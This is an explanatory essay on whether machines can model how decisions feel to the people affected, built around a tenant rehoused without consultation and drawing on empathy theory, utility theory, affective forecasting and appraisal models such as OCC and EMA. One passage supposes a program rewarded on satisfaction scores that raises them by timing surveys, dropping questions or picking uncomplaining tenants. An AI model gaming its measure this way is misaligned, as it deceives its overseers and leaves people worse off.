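# Can machines model how decisions feel to the people affected by them?

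## What does it mean to model how a decision feels to someone?

To model how a decision feels to someone is to represent what it is like for the person who lives with the consequences, whether or not they helped make it. People constantly do this for one another, with mixed success, and older writers called this ability *sympathy*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, the psychologist Edward Titchener brought the word *empathy* into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"). Psychologists and philosophers have since used the word for a wide range of abilities and reactions. The psychologist Daniel Batson counted eight in 2009. His list, which Pagotto reproduces in a doctoral dissertation, includes knowing what another person thinks and feels, and feeling distress at the sight of their suffering. Two people who disagree about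 whether a machine has empathy may therefore mean different things by the word.

Suppose a housing office moves a tenant to a flat that is larger and cheaper than her old one but a long way from her sister. The office had promised her a say in where she would go, then chose the flat without asking her. Any program can score rent and floor space, and on those measures the move is an improvement. But the tenant feels it as a loss because she now lives far from her sister, and as an insult because the office broke its promise.

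### Predicting, sharing, caring and expressing

Suppose one officer handles her file. He might predict that she will be hurt and angry, feel some of that hurt and anger himself, care enough about her feelings to do something for her, or tell her that he understands, in words she recognises as true. These are four different abilities, and he could have almost any combination.

Prediction requires *cognitive empathy*, which means understanding what another person thinks and feels without necessarily feeling anything oneself. It depends on *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others. The officer needs theory of mind to understand that the tenant believed the office would consult her. If he then works out from her situation, history and concerns that she will feel insulted, he is doing *affective perspective-taking*. Not everyone likes the term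 cognitive empathy, because many people expect empathy to involve knowing from the inside how someone feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the term often covers any way of correctly working out another person's feelings, so someone who infers a woman's sadness from her diagnosis and a general knowledge of depression would count as empathising with her.

*Affective empathy* is coming to feel something like what another person feels, because they feel it. On one common account, the shared feeling must also be about the same thing. If the officer and the tenant are both angry when she visits, but he is angry because his manager refused him a holiday, he does not share her anger.

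*Emotional contagion* is more basic. A person picks up a mood from the people around them and experiences it as their own, often without noticing where it came from. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), the philosopher Adam Smith described how grief and joy seem to pass between people before the observer knows the cause. He thought anger worked differently, because the sight of a furious man tends to set us against him until we learn what provoked him. Someone in the waiting room who sees the tenant shouting but hasn't heard about the promise will probably side with the clerk.

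*Empathic concern* means being motivated by another person's feelings to help them or avoid harming them. The Stanford entry treats it as a feeling *for* the other person, which need not resemble what that person feels. The tenant is angry, but an officer concerned about her may feel sorry for her.

In *Empathy in the Age of AI*, the paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos uses the term "communicative empathy" for the ability to express understanding. He distinguishes it from affective empathy, cognitive empathy and "moral empathy", which means letting another person's own conception of their suffering change how one responds to them. Lantos holds that each of these can exist without the others, and the housing office provides examples of this.

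An officer who has handled complaints for twenty years can predict when the tenant will be angry without feeling anything himself. A new clerk who walks into a room full of angry tenants may become tense and irritable without knowing why, and so could not predict how they will feel when the next letter comes.

Predicting how someone will feel about a decision is also different from caring about them. An officer who knows exactly how the tenant will react might post the letter late on a Friday so that nobody has to take her call. His colleague, who wishes her well, might have picked the flat himself as a pleasant surprise, misjudging how she would feel. The office may well have made its decision through this kind of well-meant mistake.

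Sharing someone's feeling does not guarantee caring about them. The Stanford entry describes *personal distress*, in which another person's suffering makes the observer feel bad for himself, and cases where the observer is so overwhelmed by the shared feeling that he has no attention left for the sufferer. An officer in that state might end the interview early. People can also care without sharing the feeling, since a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough to prompt help. A supervisor could read the file calmly and then spend the afternoon looking for a flat near the sister.

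Expressing empathy is separate from predicting, sharing or caring about what someone feels. A form letter can begin "We understand how difficult this must be" when nobody at the organization has done any of these. An officer who has done all three may manage only to ask the person to sign at the bottom.

In people, these abilities tend to occur together. In the Stanford entry's example, a mourner at a child's funeral may catch the sadness in the room, imagine how the parents feel, feel sorry for them and also worry about work waiting at home. Zaki (2016), in *Empathy*, also distinguishes understanding, sharing and the motivation to help, and adds that people who share and understand another's state often feel compelled to help. We can therefore usually infer one ability from another. For example, a person who finds the right words has usually noticed something about how the other person feels.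 This inference rests on long experience of human beings and may not hold for anything else.

### Coplan's three conditions

Because "empathy" has so many meanings, the philosopher Amy Coplan argued for a narrower definition in *Will the Real Empathy Please Stand Up?* (2011). She defined it as an imaginative process in which an observer simulates another person's psychological states, in that person's situation, while keeping a clear distinction between self and other. In *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*, Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024) break her account into three conditions that are each necessary, and together sufficient, for empathy.

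- *Affective matching.* The observer feels, to some degree, what the other person feels. An officer whose eyes fill when the tenant cries at his desk meets this condition, though so far he may only have caught her mood.
- *Other-oriented perspective-taking.* The observer makes an effort to imagine the situation as the other person meets it, with that person's history and present circumstances. The officer would have to consider what the sister is to this tenant, and what an official promise means to someone who has dealt with the housing office before.
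- *Self-other differentiation.* The observer does not lose track of who is who, or of his own commitments. The officer can enter into the tenant's anger and still believe that the office had to move her.

The definition is demanding. A system that feels nothing fails on affective matching, however good its forecasts. The same system might pass under a looser definition that requires only knowledge of what others feel. This difference comes from the definitions, not from evidence about machines, so it is more informative to ask about predicting, sharing, caring and expressing separately.

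### In her place, or as her

Coplan's condition of other-oriented perspective-taking raises a difficulty much older than her paper. The officer can imagine the tenant's position in two ways. He can ask how he would feel if the office moved *him*, which psychologists call the imagine-self perspective, or how she feels, given who she is, which they call imagine-other.

Smith seems to recommend both. Near the start of his book he writes that we form an idea of other people's feelings only by "conceiving what we ourselves should feel in the like situation". Much later he says that a man condoling with a friend on the death of an only son must imagine *being* the friend: "I not only change circumstances with you, but I change persons and characters." Fontaine (2023), in *Smith at 300*, contrasts "If I were in your place" with "If I were you in your place". He thinks that imagining only the change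 of circumstances does little to help anyone understand how the other person feels, and may leave that person feeling misunderstood.

Suppose the officer would welcome more space and a lower rent. His own sister lives abroad, and they keep in touch by phone. He has worked in offices all his life and thinks missed consultations are normal. When he imagines himself in the tenant's place, he brings all of this with him and concludes that she will be pleased once she has seen the kitchen. He has sincerely tried to imagine how she would feel, but has learned how he himself would feel. Coplan calls this "pseudo-empathy".

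Imagining being the tenant is supposed to correct the error, but it requires knowing a great deal about her. In *Imagining Being Someone Else*, Heidi Maibom reports the philosopher Peter Goldie's objection that to take another person's perspective fully, one would have to represent her background beliefs, moods, attitudes and the rest of her personality. The officer has only her file, and he will fill the gaps with guesses about what tenants, or sisters, are generally like. He may picture a lonely woman who cannot manage without her family, when she minds the distance because her sister depends on her. Because the result feels like her point of view, he has less reason to doubt it than if he had knowingly relied on his own.

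The officer may also imagine feelings that the tenant does not have. Smith describes a mother listening to her sick baby. She adds her own fears for the future to the baby's suffering, but the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. In the same way, an officer who knows that the office did consult the family next door will imagine an extra grievance that the tenant cannot have until somebody tells her.

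Coplan and Goldie draw opposite conclusions from this. Coplan reserves the term "empathy" for the other-oriented exercise. Goldie argued in "Anti-Empathy" (2011; abstract on PhilPeople's *Peter Goldie* page) against the idea that it is ethically good to try to imagine being another person, though he did not object to putting oneself in the other's shoes. The Stanford entry's reply to Goldie is that understanding someone cannot require becoming her, since nobody can become someone else. The observer can only approximate her perspective, by setting aside attitudes of his that she does not share and taking on, in imagination, attitudes of hers that he does not share. The approximation can be better or worse, and a living person can object when it is wrong.

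Experiments suggest that imagining yourself in someone's situation has different effects on you from imagining how that person feels. *Emotion regulation of others’ positive and negative emotions* summarises a study by Batson and two colleagues in which participants listened to a radio interview with someone in serious need. Some were told to stay detached, some to imagine how they would feel in that situation, and some to imagine how the speaker felt. Both imagining groups reported more empathy and more motivation to help than the detached group. Those who imagined themselves in the situation also reported more personal distress. Because the comparison group was trying to stay objective, the result cannot show how much imagining raised concern and how much detachment lowered it.

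The evidence that imagining the other person makes anyone more *accurate* is weaker. In research by Lobchuk and colleagues, family members and friends caring for cancer patients came somewhat closer to the patients' own symptom ratings when they took the imagine-other perspective. But *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress amongst parents of children with cancer* warns that these studies measured accuracy poorly. In the 25 experiments Eyal, Steffel and Epley ran for *Perspective Mistaking*, telling people to adopt another person's perspective did not improve their insight into that person, as Nautilus' *Taking Another Person's Perspective Doesn't Help You Understand Them* reports. Eyal and her colleagues recommend *getting* perspective over taking it, which for the housing office would have meant asking the tenant, as it had promised to do.

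### Language models and words of sympathy

A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to continue it, and usually trained further to answer requests. It handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually followed in the training text. Much of that text comes from people consoling others, apologising or describing how they felt, so a model that has learned to continue it well will produce convincing sympathy.

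Kidder and colleagues asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, about a job candidate whom an employer had rejected over a gap in employment, which the candidate had spent caring for a dying parent. The model gave a compassionate-sounding answer and favoured reconsidering the candidate. Kidder and colleagues nevertheless hold that language models fail Coplan's conditions, because they cannot match feelings and because they attribute mental states by predicting tokens, without imagining anyone's perspective. They allow that a sufficiently advanced model could still attribute those states accurately. Lantos goes further and says that a well-trained model produces exactly this kind of fluent expression with no moral engagement. In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) credit AI with some cognitive empathy already, doubt that it can share experiences, and argue that the systems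 of their day are a poor guide to what artificial empathy could become.

The words alone are not enough to decide between these views. If the housing office has a language model write to the tenant, and the letter apologises for the distance from her sister and for the broken promise, that is good evidence that the model can express understanding. Testing whether it can predict her feelings would require changing the facts, for example by telling it that she had spent years trying to get away from her sister, and checking whether its forecast changes accordingly. Evidence of caring would have to come from what the system does when her feelings conflict with another goal, such as filling the flat by Monday. Evidence of sharing her feelings is harder to identify, since a system with no feelings could write the same letter as one that had them. Even a system that only predicts tokens might need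 some internal representation of a tenant's anger to predict what she will write next, and whether a given model has one is a question for investigation.

The tenant's case raises several questions. Rent and floor space leave out her sister and the promise. What must a model of her feelings contain, then, and how could a program compute a forecast from it? How often do the forecasts of today's language models agree with what people themselves report? If a system feels nothing, can it know what she feels, or only which words usually go with a case like hers? Would a more intelligent system automatically come to care about her, or would somebody have to build it to be moved by what others feel, and how? The tenant herself may want an accurate forecast, a better flat, a hearing from someone who could be moved by what she says, or the say the office promised her.

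## What must a model of feelings contain that a model of outcomes leaves out?

A program that scored the tenant's move by rent and floor space would be following a standard rule of decision theory. For each decision d open to it, the program lists the outcomes o that might follow and estimates how probable each one is. It multiplies each probability by a number for how good that outcome would be, adds up the products, and picks the decision with the largest total:

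choose the d that maximises Σ P(o | d) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

P(o | d) is the probability of outcome o given decision d. The *utility function* U assigns a number to each outcome, and economists call the probability-weighted sum of these numbers *expected utility*.

Suppose the office's program awards one point for every £10 a month the tenant saves in rent and one for every extra square metre. The distant flat saves her £80 a month and adds 12 square metres, which makes 20 points. There is a one-in-four chance that the landlord will halve the saving, which would leave 16 points. The expected utility is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 16 = 19. A flat near her sister saves £20 a month and adds 3 square metres, for a certain 5 points. The program picks the distant flat, which is the right answer given its utility function U.

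The rule allows U to include more than rent and space, but in practice designers fill it with what they can count. Businesses mostly count money. Health services often count years of life, giving less weight to a year in poor health than to one in good health. Economists who want to get closer to what people value infer it from behaviour. If tenants regularly pay £50 a month more to live near relatives, U can value living near relatives at £50 a month. U then accounts for the sister, though only at the price an average tenant would pay. It still omits the broken promise, because there is no market in which tenants pay for promises to be kept.

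An American housing experiment suggests how much a money-only U can miss. Between 1994 and 1998 the Moving to Opportunity programme ran a lottery for 4,604 low-income families in public housing. Winners received vouchers towards the rent of a private home, in most cases in a less poor neighbourhood, and losers received nothing. Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues (2012), in *Neighborhood Effects on the Long-Term Well-Being of Low-Income Adults*, compared the groups 10 to 15 years later. They found no significant effect on the adults' economic self-sufficiency, but adults whose families had won were happier by about a tenth of a standard deviation, even though many of them never used the voucher. The researchers estimate that living in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate 13 percentage points lower raised reported happiness as much as an extra $13,000 a year would be expected to, in a group whose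 average income was about $20,000. A program that maximised earnings would have rated the vouchers as close to worthless. These families had applied to move, about three-quarters of them largely to get away from gangs and drugs, so the result is no evidence that people enjoy being moved without a say.

### What people choose and what they feel

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argue in *Back to Bentham?* that people's choices are the wrong measure of how an outcome feels. They distinguish *decision utility*, the value of an outcome as inferred from what a person chooses, from *experienced utility*, how good or bad the outcome feels while the person lives through it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant experienced utility when he wrote about utility in 1789. Economists later abandoned it because they thought nobody could measure private feelings, or needed to, since a rational person chooses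 whatever will feel best.

Kahneman and his co-authors describe a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally and the other gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between them. Judged by his choices, the toasters are equally good, but his gasp of pain when he is shocked shows that they are not.

People with normal memories show smaller gaps of the same kind. Most will refuse an even bet unless they could win roughly twice what they could lose. A U inferred from those refusals would make losing £10 about twice as bad as winning £10 is good. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues, in *Loss aversion is an affective forecasting error*, found that this asymmetry belonged more to people's forecasts than to their feelings after the event. They had expected to dwell on losses more than they did. (Language models have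 a mismatch of their own. When Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had models rate how gains and losses would feel, the ratings did not reliably explain the models' choices better than the money did.)

Even with a good model of tenants' feelings, an office would still have reasons not to ignore what tenants choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin reject one argument against paternalism, that people generally know what is good for them, but say that the value of freedom and the risk of abused power supply better ones. They also apply experienced utility only where somebody has separately judged that feelings are what matters.

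### A minute and a half in cold water

Experienced utility is still too vague a target for a model, because "how it felt" can mean how each moment felt or how the person remembers it. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) contrasts the two.

Thirty-two male students each put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, they kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenters, without telling them, warmed the water to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students did the short trial first. Throughout both trials, they turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. The dial stood at about 8.4 after a minute in both trials, and had fallen by an average of 2.65 points by the end of the long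 trial.

The experimenters then asked each student which trial he would repeat. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus another half-minute, so anyone minimising pain would have picked the short one. Twenty-two of the 32 picked the long one. Among the 21 whose discomfort had clearly dropped at the end, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 had felt little or no relief, and they split almost evenly. In a repeat without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial, so rating the pain does not explain the result. Most of the original group knew that the long trial had lasted longer but didn't use that fact when choosing.

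Kahneman and colleagues explain the choices by a *peak-end* pattern: people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last one. An earlier experiment showed people two series of ratings of somebody else's discomfort, made every five minutes: 2-5-8 and 2-5-8-4. The second has a higher total (19 against 15) but a lower peak-end average (6 against 8), and people judged it much less unpleasant. So observers show the same pattern as sufferers, and a system trained on observers' overall judgements would probably learn it.

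The Bentham paper also sets out how to evaluate an episode if feeling is what counts. It assumes that adding a neutral stretch changes nothing, that improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and that swapping one stretch for a better one makes the whole better. The paper proves that, under these assumptions, an episode's *total utility* must be the sum over time of its momentary feelings, after a suitable rescaling of the ratings. Dread and bitter memories count too, at the moments when the person has them. The total depends only on how long the person spends at each level of feeling, so the order of the moments doesn't matter. Some people will resist ignoring order, since a life that goes from bad to good may seem better than the same moments in reverse.

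It is unclear how far this carries over to a housing decision. Kahneman and colleagues tested short episodes in which people could only endure or watch, and they call their findings illustrative. According to a later paper by Levine and colleagues, Ariely and Loewenstein argued that people ignore duration partly because they take a request for an overall rating to mean an average, which does not depend on length. That is a good objection to the ratings, but a weaker one to the cold-water choices, because the students were deciding what would happen to their own hands.

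Momentary, remembered and anticipated feelings can differ, and a model must be designed to predict one of them. For the tenant, momentary feeling is her mood as she waits for the second bus to her sister's on a wet Tuesday. Remembered feeling is what she reports about the move in a survey a year later. Anticipated feeling is what she says at the desk before she has spent a night in the flat. A model could predict her survey answer perfectly and still be badly wrong about her mood at the bus stop.

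### How well people forecast their own feelings

The simplest way to learn how the move will feel is to ask her in advance. Psychologists call her answer an *affective forecast* and have compared many forecasts with the feelings people later report.

People usually predict valence correctly, meaning whether something will be pleasant or unpleasant, but they are worse at predicting how intense a feeling will be and how long it will last (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005). Sometimes they guess too low, as when shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. More often they guess too high, which Wilson and Gilbert call the *impact bias*. Gilbert and Ebert (2002) list events whose effects people have mispredicted, including moving house and being insulted, and these two cover most of the tenant's case. *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased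 Beliefs?* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2020) found the impact bias in people who bought a home, who became more satisfied with their lives but overestimated how much of the gain would last.

Part of the error arises because people underestimate how much they will adapt. They get used to things, explain them away and find other things to think about. The Bentham paper describes another mistake, judging a long-lasting state by the change that begins it. Someone asked to imagine life as a paraplegic imagines the accident, and a tenant asked to imagine living across town may likewise imagine moving day.

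Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, suspected that the way researchers worded the question caused some of the error. Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, they asked students to rate from 1 to 9 how happy they would be a few days after Barack Obama won. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3, and Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5. Within three days of Obama's win, half the students rated how happy they were feeling in general, in a question that didn't mention the election. As in other studies of the impact bias, the McCain supporters were much happier than they had predicted, by 1.4 standard deviations, and the Obama supporters were less happy than they had predicted. Across both groups, predicted and reported happiness correlated at only .30.

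The remaining students rated how happy they were *about Obama's election*. On this question, the McCain supporters' forecasts were accurate, the Obama supporters had guessed slightly too low, and the correlation between forecasts and ratings was .89. That figure overstates the forecasters' accuracy a little, because it pools two camps with opposite feelings about the result, and knowing which side one was on would produce a good part of it. In a follow-up, at least three-quarters of students who were asked how happy they would feel "in general" after an election said they had taken the question to be about the result, so researchers who then measured general happiness were not measuring what people had forecast.

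In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert objected that a review of earlier studies, which Levine's group had published alongside the experiments, omitted many contrary findings and miscoded others. Levine's group answered in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern held after they made the exclusions and recoding their critics had recommended. The two sides disagree mostly about how large the bias is and which forecasts it affects. Even on Levine's account, people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood.

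For a model of the tenant, the distinction matters more than the size of the bias. She may be right that the broken promise will make her furious whenever she thinks of it, but wrong that it will spoil most of her days. If the office's program forecasts a mild dip in her mood over the year, that doesn't show she is exaggerating her anger, because the forecast is about her overall mood rather than how she feels when she thinks of the promise.

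### Comparing one person's feelings with another's

So far the office has only had to compare how the tenant would feel in one flat with how she would feel in another. Suppose a family of five also needs the flat near her sister. If feelings are to guide the office's choice between the two households, it has to weigh her disappointment against theirs.

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins doubted that anyone could scientifically compare one person's feelings with another's. A person's choices reveal that she prefers one flat to another, and perhaps how strongly compared with other things she wants, but they provide no unit for comparing her loss with someone else's. Robbins recalled a story about a Brahmin who told a British official that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could not think of an observation that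 would prove him wrong. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of happiness was an ethical assumption, though he did not rule out making it.

John Harsanyi, another economist, proposed a way round this in the 1950s. The official should compare being one person in one situation with being another person in a different situation. For example, is it better to be the tenant, with her attachments and history, living across town, or the mother of the family, with hers, living in two rooms? Philosophers call such rankings *extended preferences*. Like Smith's exercise of imagining being the other person, this takes a great deal of knowledge about the people involved. Harsanyi thought that sufficiently informed people would all arrive at the same ranking. He believed any disagreement must come from a difference in their biology or upbringing, which one could add to the description of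 the lives they were ranking.

The philosopher John Broome replied that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. A solitary man and a sociable one may each know exactly what the other's life is like and what made them solitary or sociable, yet still disagree about which life is better to have. Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2018), find the idea of an extended preference more intelligible than many critics do, but doubt that it can rescue the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. They think any worked-out version will conflict with that theory, yield too few comparisons to be useful, or commit its defenders to other claims they should not want. In a separate paper, they consider combining different people's extended preferences into one ranking and meet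 a problem related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule over three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

These objections apply to comparisons derived from preferences. For comparisons of feelings, there is some direct evidence. In the Bentham paper, Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 colonoscopy patients every minute, and the patients gave no ratings until afterwards. The peak-end average of the observer's estimates correlated at .71 with the patients' later judgements. For other patients, who rated their own discomfort every minute, the correlation was .67. An outsider could hardly have done so well if each patient had been using a private scale. But the observer could see only what patients showed, so the test would miss someone who feels a great deal but shows and reports little.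 A grievance about a promise is also harder to see than pain.

Reports also depend on what a person has learned to expect. Amartya Sen, in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), pointed out that people who have been deprived for a long time may come to take pleasure in small mercies. If the mother has spent ten years in damp rooms, she may rate two dry ones 7, the same score the tenant gives a flat with a garden. A program that took both scores at face value would keep assigning the better flats to people who are used to them.

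Even the Moving to Opportunity result depends on an assumption about scales. Interviewers offered three answers: very happy, pretty happy and not too happy. Calculating an average requires assuming how happiness is distributed within each answer. The economists Bond and Lang show that, with large samples, one can almost always reverse a ranking of two groups by stretching the scale differently. They report that whether the programme made people happier on average depends on whether happiness follows a normal distribution, which is a symmetrical bell curve, or a log-normal one, in which a few people are very much happier than the rest. The result still has some value, since one can argue about which distribution is more plausible, but the answers alone can't establish whether average happiness rose.

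Going back to rent and floor space wouldn't solve the office's problem, because counting a pound saved as equally good for everyone is also a crude comparison between people. But the office doesn't always need a full solution. To choose between two flats for the same tenant, it only needs to compare them on her own scale.

### Why not put feelings into U?

A defender of the outcome optimiser can accept all of this and answer that outcomes can include feelings. "She lives across town and misses her sister" and "she lives across town and is glad of the quiet" would then be separate outcomes, each with its own estimated probability and utility. The optimiser can also account for how the office decides, by treating a flat assigned without asking and the same flat assigned after a conversation as different outcomes.

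This is formally correct, and the rule does not need changing. But the rule takes P and U as given, and all the difficulty lies in supplying them. In the earlier calculation, the distant flat led by 19 points to 5. If living there would feel more than 14 points worse to the tenant than living near her sister, the choice reverses. The formula cannot determine whether the right figure is 4 or 40. Even with feelings included in U, someone must still build a model that forecasts what this particular tenant will feel and converts that feeling into points on the same scale as rent.

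Making the feeling a system's goal also creates a problem, because the system can observe only reports of that feeling. Suppose the office rewards its program according to tenants' satisfaction scores after a year. The program could raise the scores by finding better flats. It could also raise them without improving anyone's life, by surveying people on the day they collect their keys, dropping the question about promises, or giving the flats to tenants who seldom complain.

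Researchers have raised patients' ratings of a procedure while adding to their discomfort. In a trial of 682 colonoscopy patients, also described in the Bentham paper, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of the patients, without telling them. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came just before, and the group as a whole gave the procedure better ratings. The aim was respectable, since patients who remembered the examination more favorably might be more willing to return for another. The memory also outlasts the minute, so it arguably deserves some weight. But a program rewarded for ratings would be rewarded for adding the minute whether or not it helped the patient.

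Some researchers have used pre-programmed beepers to ask people how they feel at random moments. This makes it harder for a system to get good reports by staging one good ending, but the system could still teach tenants to expect less.

### What the model needs

A model of how the move will feel to the tenant would therefore need the following.

- *A stated target.* "How will she feel?" has to become something like "how angry will she be about the promise on the day the letter arrives?" or "what will her average mood be over the first year?"
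- *Her own concerns.* The model needs to know that her sister depends on her, if that is why she minds the distance. Programs built on appraisal theories, which derive an emotion from how a person evaluates an event against her goals, expectations and control, take such concerns as their starting point.
- *The way the office decided.* The description of an outcome has to record whether anybody consulted her, because people respond to how an authority treats them as well as to what they receive, as research on fair procedure has found.
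- *A time course.* Her anger at the letter may fade in a month while the bus journey goes on wearing her down. A single score would hide this.
- *A common scale*, wherever the office sets her feelings against someone else's. Whoever builds the model should say what assumption makes the two comparable, and check whether another plausible one would reverse the decision.
- *A check against her own account.* Self-report, the affected person's own statement of what they feel, has all the weaknesses described above, but nobody else is in her position. The office would have to ask her about the same feeling, over the same period, as the model forecast, and leave the asking to someone who gains nothing from a good score.

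## How can a program compute what someone will feel?

Most programs that forecast feelings are based on *appraisal theory*, which psychologists developed to explain why the same event can upset one person and leave another unmoved. According to the theory, a person's emotion comes from her *appraisal* of the event, which is her judgment of how it fits her goals and expectations and how much control she has over it. Penn State's *Cognitive Appraisal Theory*, a textbook chapter, presents the psychologist Klaus Scherer's version as a series of questions: Does this affect me? What does it do to my goals, and who caused it? Can I cope with it? Finally, does it fit my own standards and those of the people around me?

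Appraisals are useful in a program because there are far fewer of them than events. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) point out in *Affective cognition* that spilling coffee, missing a bus and falling off a bicycle all involve unexpectedly losing something. A program can therefore compute a few appraisals from a description of the event and of what the person wants and believes, then apply a rule that turns them into emotions, without storing an emotion for every possible mishap.

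### The tenant's move in numbers

The simplest appraisal is whether an event helps or harms what the person cares about. The numbers in this example are invented. Each change is scored from −1 (much worse) to +1 (much better), and each set of weights adds up to 1.

| | Change | Office's weight | Tenant's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Floor space | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sister's nearness | −1 | 0 | 0.6 |
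| Weighted total | | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The office averages the scores for rent and space and gets +0.5. The tenant also counts the distance from her sister, so her total is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.4. The office and the tenant agree on every fact, including the distance, and differ only in the weights. With these scores, the move is a loss for her if she puts more than one-third of the total weight on being near her sister.

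A total of −0.4 means that the move is bad for her, but she could be sad, frightened or furious about it. To narrow this down, the program needs to know what she expected. The flat near her sister offered a quarter of the saving and a quarter of the extra space, so by her weights it scores 0.3 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.125 = +0.05. She expected to end up there because the office had promised her a say. The move in the letter scores 0.45 less than she expected, and this shortfall is her disappointment.

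In 1988, Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published a scheme, now usually called OCC, that sorts emotions by what the person is reacting to. People are pleased or displeased about events depending on their goals, approve or disapprove of people's actions depending on their standards, and like or dislike things depending on their tastes. Anger requires both displeasure at an event and disapproval of whoever caused it. OCC became popular with programmers because a computer can check such conditions one by one.

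Suppose the program calculates the tenant's anger by multiplying her disappointment by a number from 0 to 1 that represents how responsible she holds the office. If a burst pipe had ruined the near flat the day before she was due to choose, that number might be 0.1. Her anger would then be 0.045, so she would be disappointed but hardly angry. In fact, the near flat was free and the office didn't ask her. With responsibility at 0.9, her anger is about 0.4.

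To set the responsibility figure, a program needs to know more than who sent the letter. *EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) lists what a program would have to represent, including whether the other party intended the harm, whether they foresaw it, and whether someone else forced them into it. If the officer's manager ordered him to fill the flat by Monday, the tenant may blame the manager.

The multiplication rule can also miss anger. If the office had picked the near flat without asking her, she might still have resented it, but the program would have forecast no anger because there was no disappointment to multiply. The promise therefore has to be one of her concerns, with its own weight.

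### EMA and the pigeon

OCC classifies emotions but does not describe how a person moves from one to the next. Marsella and Gratch built EMA ("EMotion and Adaptation") to model this. Its input is a description of the situation as the person sees it: what she believes has happened, what she intends, which future events depend on which others, how probable each one is, and how much she wants or fears it. EMA computes its appraisals from this description. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo give some of the rules. An event is relevant if its utility is above 1 or below -1, desirable if its utility is above zero, and likely if its probability is above 0.5. A harm that may still happen produces fear, and a harm for which someone else is to blame produces anger.

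The emotion triggers *coping*. The person can try to change the situation, or she can change her own goals and beliefs about it. EMA then appraises the situation again, and the cycle continues. The tenant might first appeal against the decision. If she loses, she might tell herself that her sister was growing tired of daily visits. Suppose this lowers the weight on her sister from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the combined weight on rent and space to 0.7. The same flat now scores 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.05. This is one way to compute the adaptation that people tend to leave out when they forecast their own feelings.

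Marsella and Gratch illustrate the cycle with an accident that happened while they were filming actors, when a pigeon flew in through the window. Within 2.6 seconds, an actor holding an umbrella looked surprised and then frightened, raised the umbrella to hit the bird, relaxed, and began to worry about it. Some theorists explain such sequences by proposing two kinds of appraisal, one fast and one slow. In EMA, appraisal is always fast, and the delays come from perceiving and reasoning, which keep changing what is being appraised.

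The pigeon example is weak evidence for EMA. Marsella and Gratch do not claim to know what the actor felt, and they admit that the builders of a model with several interacting processes can make it fit the timing of any particular scene by adjusting how the processes interact. They report better support from earlier work, in which EMA's output was consistent with what people said when they imagined slowly developing situations. But someone still has to set the utilities, and the Waterloo slides include the question of whether these are "arbitrarily chosen", which also applies to the 0.6 for the tenant's sister.

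### Inferring what a person wants

A program can sometimes estimate such weights from a person's past behaviour. Let m stand for one possible set of desires and beliefs, b for her past behaviour, o for the event and e for an emotion. The calculation has three steps.

- *Infer her desires and beliefs.* By Bayes' rule, P(m | b) is proportional to P(b | m) × P(m). A set of desires becomes more probable if it would have made her behaviour likely.
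- *Appraise the event.* For each m, compute A(o, m), the appraisals that a person with those desires and beliefs would make.
- *Predict the emotion.* P(e | o, b) = Σ P(e | A(o, m)) × P(m | b), summed over every m.

Suppose that one tenant in five cares strongly about living near a relative, and that our tenant once turned down a bigger flat across town. Suppose also that 70% of tenants who care strongly would have refused that flat, as would 10% of the others (these numbers are invented too). Her refusal raises the probability that she cares strongly from 20% to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.08), or about 64%. If the new move would make 90% of tenants who care strongly unhappy, and 20% of the others, the forecast that she will be unhappy rises from 34% to about 65%.

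Ong and colleagues tested a model of this kind on gambling, where they could assume that everyone wants more money. They showed 100 people a stick figure spinning a wheel with three prizes, such as $25, $60 and $100, and asked them to rate, on a nine-point scale, how strongly he would feel each of eight emotions. The researchers then tried seven features of the spin as predictors, including the prizes he had missed and how close the pointer came to the next prize. Three features predicted most of the emotions: the amount he won, the *prediction error* (the amount he won minus the wheel's average payout), and the size of that error regardless of sign.

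With data from later experiments added, making 3,048 observations from 690 people, the formula for happiness was roughly:

happiness = constant + 0.0405 × amount won + 0.036 × prediction error − 0.015 × size of the error.

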